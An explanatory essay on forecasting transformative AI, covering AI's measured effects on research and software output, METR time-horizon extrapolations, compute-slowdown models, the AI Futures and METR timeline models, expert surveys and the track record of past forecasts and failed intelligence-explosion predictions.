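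*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics covered by science as a whole shrank by about 5%. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold gap doesn't show how much AI increases output. The range of topics may have narrowed because AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data. Most of the papers predate the AI agents of 2026.

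In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student there, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Prominent economists had praised the paper, which seemed to offer much better evidence than they had before. Toner-Rodgers claimed that more than 1,000 materials scientists at one company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents after the company introduced an AI tool. These figures are not evidence that AI speeds up research or that it doesn't. The case is a reason to wait for data that others can check, especially when a result is so precise and welcome.

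### More code, few more products

In software, researchers can trace AI's effects from the code programmers write to the products people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

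This is roughly what the weak-link model predicts. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and faster programming doesn't automatically speed up those steps. There are other possible explanations. AI may produce more code for the same feature, and some of the extra work may not have reached customers yet. Downloads are also an imperfect measure, because a better version of a program can be valuable without attracting new users. Still, anyone who measured progress by coding activity would have greatly overestimated the change in finished software.

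Productivity statistics cover the whole economy, but small effects take a long time to show up in them. Suppose that productivity growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year. If AI added 1.5 points a year, the increase would be distinguishable from chance after about four years. Jones and Tonetti cite two lower estimates for the coming decade. Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.7 points a year, which would take about 18 years to detect, and Daron Acemoglu estimates less than 0.1 points, which would take centuries.

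A steady growth rate would also be ambiguous. Charles Jones suggests that electricity, computers and the internet may have kept US growth from falling below its usual 2% a year, and that AI might do the same. In that case, AI could be very valuable without visibly accelerating growth.

The statistics are better suited to testing the fastest forecasts. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the historical rate, and passes 6% by 2030. A few more years of growth near 2% would rule out that timetable, but not the slower scenario, in which growth reaches only 2.5% in 50 years.

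## How much should compounding discovery change a forecast of transformative AI?

Many forecasters extend a trend in AI capabilities and adjust it for any acceleration they expect, because they can't wait for productivity statistics to rule out the fastest scenarios. The effect of that adjustment depends on how far the trend still has to go.

### Near and distant targets

METR's current tasks can measure time horizons only up to about 16 hours. A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, is about seven doublings beyond that. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. The table shows how long AI would take to reach three targets if each later doubling takes the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 10% more.

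| Target | Doublings | Constant doublings | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 7 | 28 months | 21 months | 38 months |
| about 130 work-years | 14 | 56 months | 31 months | 112 months |
| about 8,400 work-years | 20 | 80 months | 35 months | 229 months |

If progress accelerates, the forecast date for the nearest target moves seven months earlier and the date for the most distant one almost four years earlier. If progress slows, those dates move ten months and more than twelve years later. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into 40 months, which is why the last 13 doublings in the table take only 14 months.

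For a nearby target, the current pace matters at least as much as any acceleration. If doublings take a constant three months, AI reaches one work-year in 21 months, the same as if doublings started at four months and got shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, gives a similar example. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one month of work. At the past doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release. Mismeasuring o1's horizon by a factor of two would shift that date by 218 days, while halving the doubling time would shift it by 2.4 years.

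A time horizon can also accelerate because of how METR defines it. An AI that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, but the same paper points out that its capabilities would not be unlimited. In the table's accelerating case, the twentieth doubling takes AI from projects of 4,200 work-years to projects of 8,400 in 16 days. That would be absurd if every doubling required a major discovery, but less so if an AI that can correct its own mistakes needs no new abilities for longer tasks. The time horizon would then rise steeply without a comparable acceleration in research or the economy.

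### From belief to probability

A forecaster who doesn't know whether progress will accelerate should make a forecast for each case and average the two, giving each the weight of its probability. Suppose transformative AI has a 70% chance of arriving by some date if progress accelerates and a 30% chance if it doesn't. With a 30% belief in acceleration, the overall forecast is

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42%

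If belief in acceleration rises to 60%, the forecast becomes

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

Doubling the belief therefore raises the forecast by 12 percentage points, which is the change in belief (30 points) multiplied by the gap between the two forecasts (40 points). That gap is small for next year, because acceleration would have little time to make a difference, and for dates so distant that transformative AI would probably have arrived either way. So the argument matters most for the years in between.

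Raising the probability of acceleration from 30% to 60% takes fairly strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, the evidence must be 3.5 times as likely if progress is accelerating as if it isn't. A hyperbola that fits a short record slightly better than an exponential is much weaker evidence. If the evidence is only 1.2 times as likely under acceleration, the probability of acceleration rises from 30% to 34% and the forecast from 42% to 44%. The observation that discoveries lead to further discoveries should hardly change the forecast, because it also holds when β is between 0 and 1, where constant research effort produces slowing growth.

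### Counting the same feedback twice

A fitted trend already includes any feedback that was operating while the data accumulated. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months and AI already makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. Without that speedup, the horizon would double every six months. If AI later makes research three times as fast as unaided research, the doubling time falls to two months. A forecaster who divides the measured four months by three gets 1.3 months, which counts the existing speedup twice.

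Forecasters can make the same error when they choose the shape of the curve. They might treat a recent upward bend as a sign that horizons grow superexponentially, then add a separate speed-up for AI's help with research. If that help caused the bend, the forecast counts it twice.

It is also a mistake to treat a fixed amount of help as a permanent increase in the growth rate. If β is positive, growth gradually returns to its old rate unless the help keeps increasing. The first model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, contained this mistake. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges the mistake and presents a replacement model.

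### If computing grows more slowly

A trend can also mislead if one of its causes is about to weaken. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out that time horizons and OpenAI's computing for research and training both grew exponentially up to 2025. In their model, the horizon depends on training computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve according to the idea production function, with computing for experiments as the only research input. In the long run, this gives

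growth of horizon = e × (growth of training computing + r × growth of experimental computing)

where e is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training computing. If both kinds of computing grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of the horizon.

If the growth of computing halves after 18 months in the earlier example with constant four-month doublings, AI will have completed 4.5 doublings by then. The 2.5 doublings still needed to reach one work-year will take eight months each, so AI will get there after 38 months instead of 28. It will reach the target 20 doublings from the start after 142 months instead of 80.

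The model requires e to stay constant as computing grows. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with computing in a roughly straight line, and the slope was similar in both families. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. Two families are limited evidence, and any real flattening would lengthen the delays.

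One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which the growth of computing slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

These dates already look too late, since they extend a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in around 14 months, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then mainly delay longer horizons. The model also assumes that extra labour can't speed up research, which rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers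 to the model, halving the growth of computing still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But the number of human researchers grows far more slowly than a workforce of AI systems might.

### How two models handle acceleration

The AI Futures model predicts when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. It extends METR's trend and then adjusts for slower growth in computing and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, prefers a superexponential trend. He argues that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite.

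With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, the model's date for fully automated coding was 2029. Replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one moved the date to 2034. But an exponential with the more recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030, so the faster current pace made up for most of the acceleration he had assumed. His colleague Eli Lifland estimates that full automation of coding requires a horizon of roughly 130 work-years, the middle row of the table above. The assumed shape of the curve matters so much in this model partly because that target is so distant.

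Kokotajlo doubted that the faster trend since 2024 was the beginning of a superexponential curve. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, including some where he had no reason to expect superexponential growth. Companies had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and they couldn't keep expanding it at the same rate once it used most of their training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Epoch's index showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026.

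Even in this model, self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than not. After AI takes over all the research, its "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, matters most. With Lifland's settings, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, and the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In the other simulations, growth in computing can still bring rapid progress. Lifland gives superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) a 30% chance of arriving within a year of automated coding and a 60% chance of arriving within three.

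Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), objects to how much the AI Futures model depends on the shape of the horizon trend. Changing the one parameter that makes successive doublings easier or harder can move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. His own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. In the notation used so far, its main equation is

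dA/dt = (L / (1−f))^a × C^z × A^(1−β)

where L is the number of human researchers, C is computing, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and a and z measure the returns to labour and computing. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest. When f is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when f is 99%, it gets 100 times as much. Kwa's ranges allow an a of about 0.2, at which 100 times the labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast.

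Kwa cautiously assumed that AI never automates all of the research, that the growth of computing slows after 2029, and that people's work on the remaining tasks always limits the pace. His median date for 99% automation is still late 2032. In his simulations, software efficiency grows extremely fast but less than exponentially. A forecast of radical change within a decade therefore doesn't require a growth rate that keeps rising, so evidence against self-sustaining acceleration is only limited evidence against such a forecast.

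The date itself deserves little weight. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes the parameters as educated guesses. He can't test it on past data, because AI did little AI research before 2025. Its agreement with the AI Futures model is weak confirmation, because he based his model on that one.

### What experts expect

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports one of the few surveys directly about acceleration. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. METR asked how likely it was that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. It measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing with improvements in algorithms.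 The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

METR then asked what participants would forecast if AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' only to 20.5%. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed neither group's forecast much, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

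The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' were above 18%. The gap remained under an assumed threefold or tenfold acceleration, since many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the events. With so few participants, these medians could easily change, but they suggest that persuading someone that AI progress will speed up may do little to persuade them that the world will be transformed.

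The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel that includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies, policy experts and superforecasters (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median panellist gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

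The panel also expects physical inputs to grow at a moderate pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast that the world's largest data centres will have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, or growth of about 17% a year. Computing power should grow faster than this, because chips are becoming more efficient and AI may take a larger share of the capacity. But the forecast suggests that the experts don't expect explosive economic growth this decade.

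In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. An AI that could do every task should also be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap can't reflect technology alone. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether researchers gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. These differences make it unwise to treat either date as a settled expert view on acceleration.

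### How well have forecasters done?

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
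| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with one large underestimate and one moderate overestimate. Revenue was nearly twice as high as expected. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct base of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that many forecasters expected would have given only $19 billion.

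People who expected human-level machines before 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally good at predicting benchmark results a year ahead. A year is too short to tell which long-run view is right, just as exponential and hyperbolic curves look alike at first. Success at predicting next year's benchmarks is therefore little reason to trust someone's forecast for 2040.

Wider groups of experts have been more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress. Updating older models has also moved their forecasts earlier. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff originally predicted AGI in 2040, but computing and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With newer data, it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

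On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was about 50 years away in 2020. By the end of 2024 it had moved to around 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. Forecasters reacted very strongly to the advances of the early 2020s, but the rapid progress since then hasn't moved the date any earlier, which is what one would expect if they had already allowed for that progress.

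AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* made the opposite error. In April 2025, it gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its engineers. That estimate came from Lifland's model of time horizons, and a May update moved it to 2029. The ranges were wide, from 2025 to 2039 in the first version and from 2026 to 2052 in the second. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that points raised by a critic writing as titotal helped the forecasters build the replacement model.

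With typical settings, the replacement model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the original, mostly because it models compounding and its limits differently. About two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated, partly because the new model allows for ideas getting harder to find and partly because it fixes a programming error. Slower growth in computing and staff, the need for computing in experiments, and changes to other parameters each add about a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that these improvements changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence about AI did.

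Naam reports that *AI 2027* predicted that AI would complete 11-hour tasks 80% of the time by July 2026. METR estimated three hours for Mythos Preview, tested that spring. Epoch's rule of thumb gives 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. By that conversion, the forecast was only about two months early on benchmarks, but it was far too high for real work on OpenAI's own research tasks.

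### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

Psychologists have found that people intuitively underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series of numbers. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

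Later results were more encouraging. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that American participants early in the pandemic tended to think of the virus as spreading linearly. Their estimates improved when the researchers told them to avoid this mistake.

This bias may explain why rapid AI progress surprises people who judge it by intuition, but it explains much less about the errors of forecasters who calculate growth. Those who underestimated AI revenue in 2025 mostly assumed exponential growth, but they expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Correcting the bias should also lead to an exponential forecast, not a superexponential one. When tested on historical data, forecasts that extend a technology's past rate of progress have shown no general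 tendency to underestimate later progress. Kurzweil, who often warned of this bias, mostly expected more progress by 2019 than occurred.

### Failed explosions and a new mechanism

The outside view, which judges a prediction by the record of similar ones, gives reason for caution. Henry Adams expected progress to approach a vertical line by 2025, and von Foerster's population curve stopped matching the actual population decades before the date when it would have reached infinity. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040.

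Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about transformative AI come more from views of history than from technical knowledge. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge claimed in 1983 that people could be more certain of a coming singularity than of its cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later took a more modest position. He thought a radical transformation was likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible, but he considered neither condition guaranteed. Bostrom's version is easier to defend because evidence can count against it. A forecaster who is sure of the singularity but not of its cause has no reason to revise the forecast when a particular cause fails.

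Failed predictions don't rule out an explosion, though. Until one happens, every prediction whose date has passed will have failed, so the record would look just as discouraging a year before a real explosion. Some predictions also failed for specific reasons, such as falling birth rates, that may not apply to AI.

Chan and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier technologies that helped to improve themselves. Faster chips run better tools for designing chips, but people still do much of the work. AI could take over a growing share of research until each software advance speeds up nearly all research. They cite estimates that the price of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If research were fully automated and efficiency alone improved that quickly, the same computing could support 100 times as many automated researchers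 after between eight months and two years. The true times would be longer, because cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in prices. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, US research effort would take more than a century to grow 100-fold.

This answers the objection that AI is just another self-improving technology, but only if AI can do nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues still place the feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and add that politics and regulation could slow deployment even after AI crosses it. Naam, who expects no sudden explosion, concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

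A forecast can combine the outside view with evidence for the new mechanism. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After four failures in four attempts, it gives the next prediction a one-in-six chance of being right, though the four examples are too different for this to be more than a rough starting point. In the earlier example, a one-in-six belief in acceleration gives a 37% chance of transformative AI by the chosen date. If the evidence for the new mechanism is 3.5 times as likely with acceleration as without it, that belief rises to 41% and the forecast to 46%. With the same evidence, someone who ignored the old failures and started with a 50% belief in acceleration would raise their forecast from 50% to 61%.
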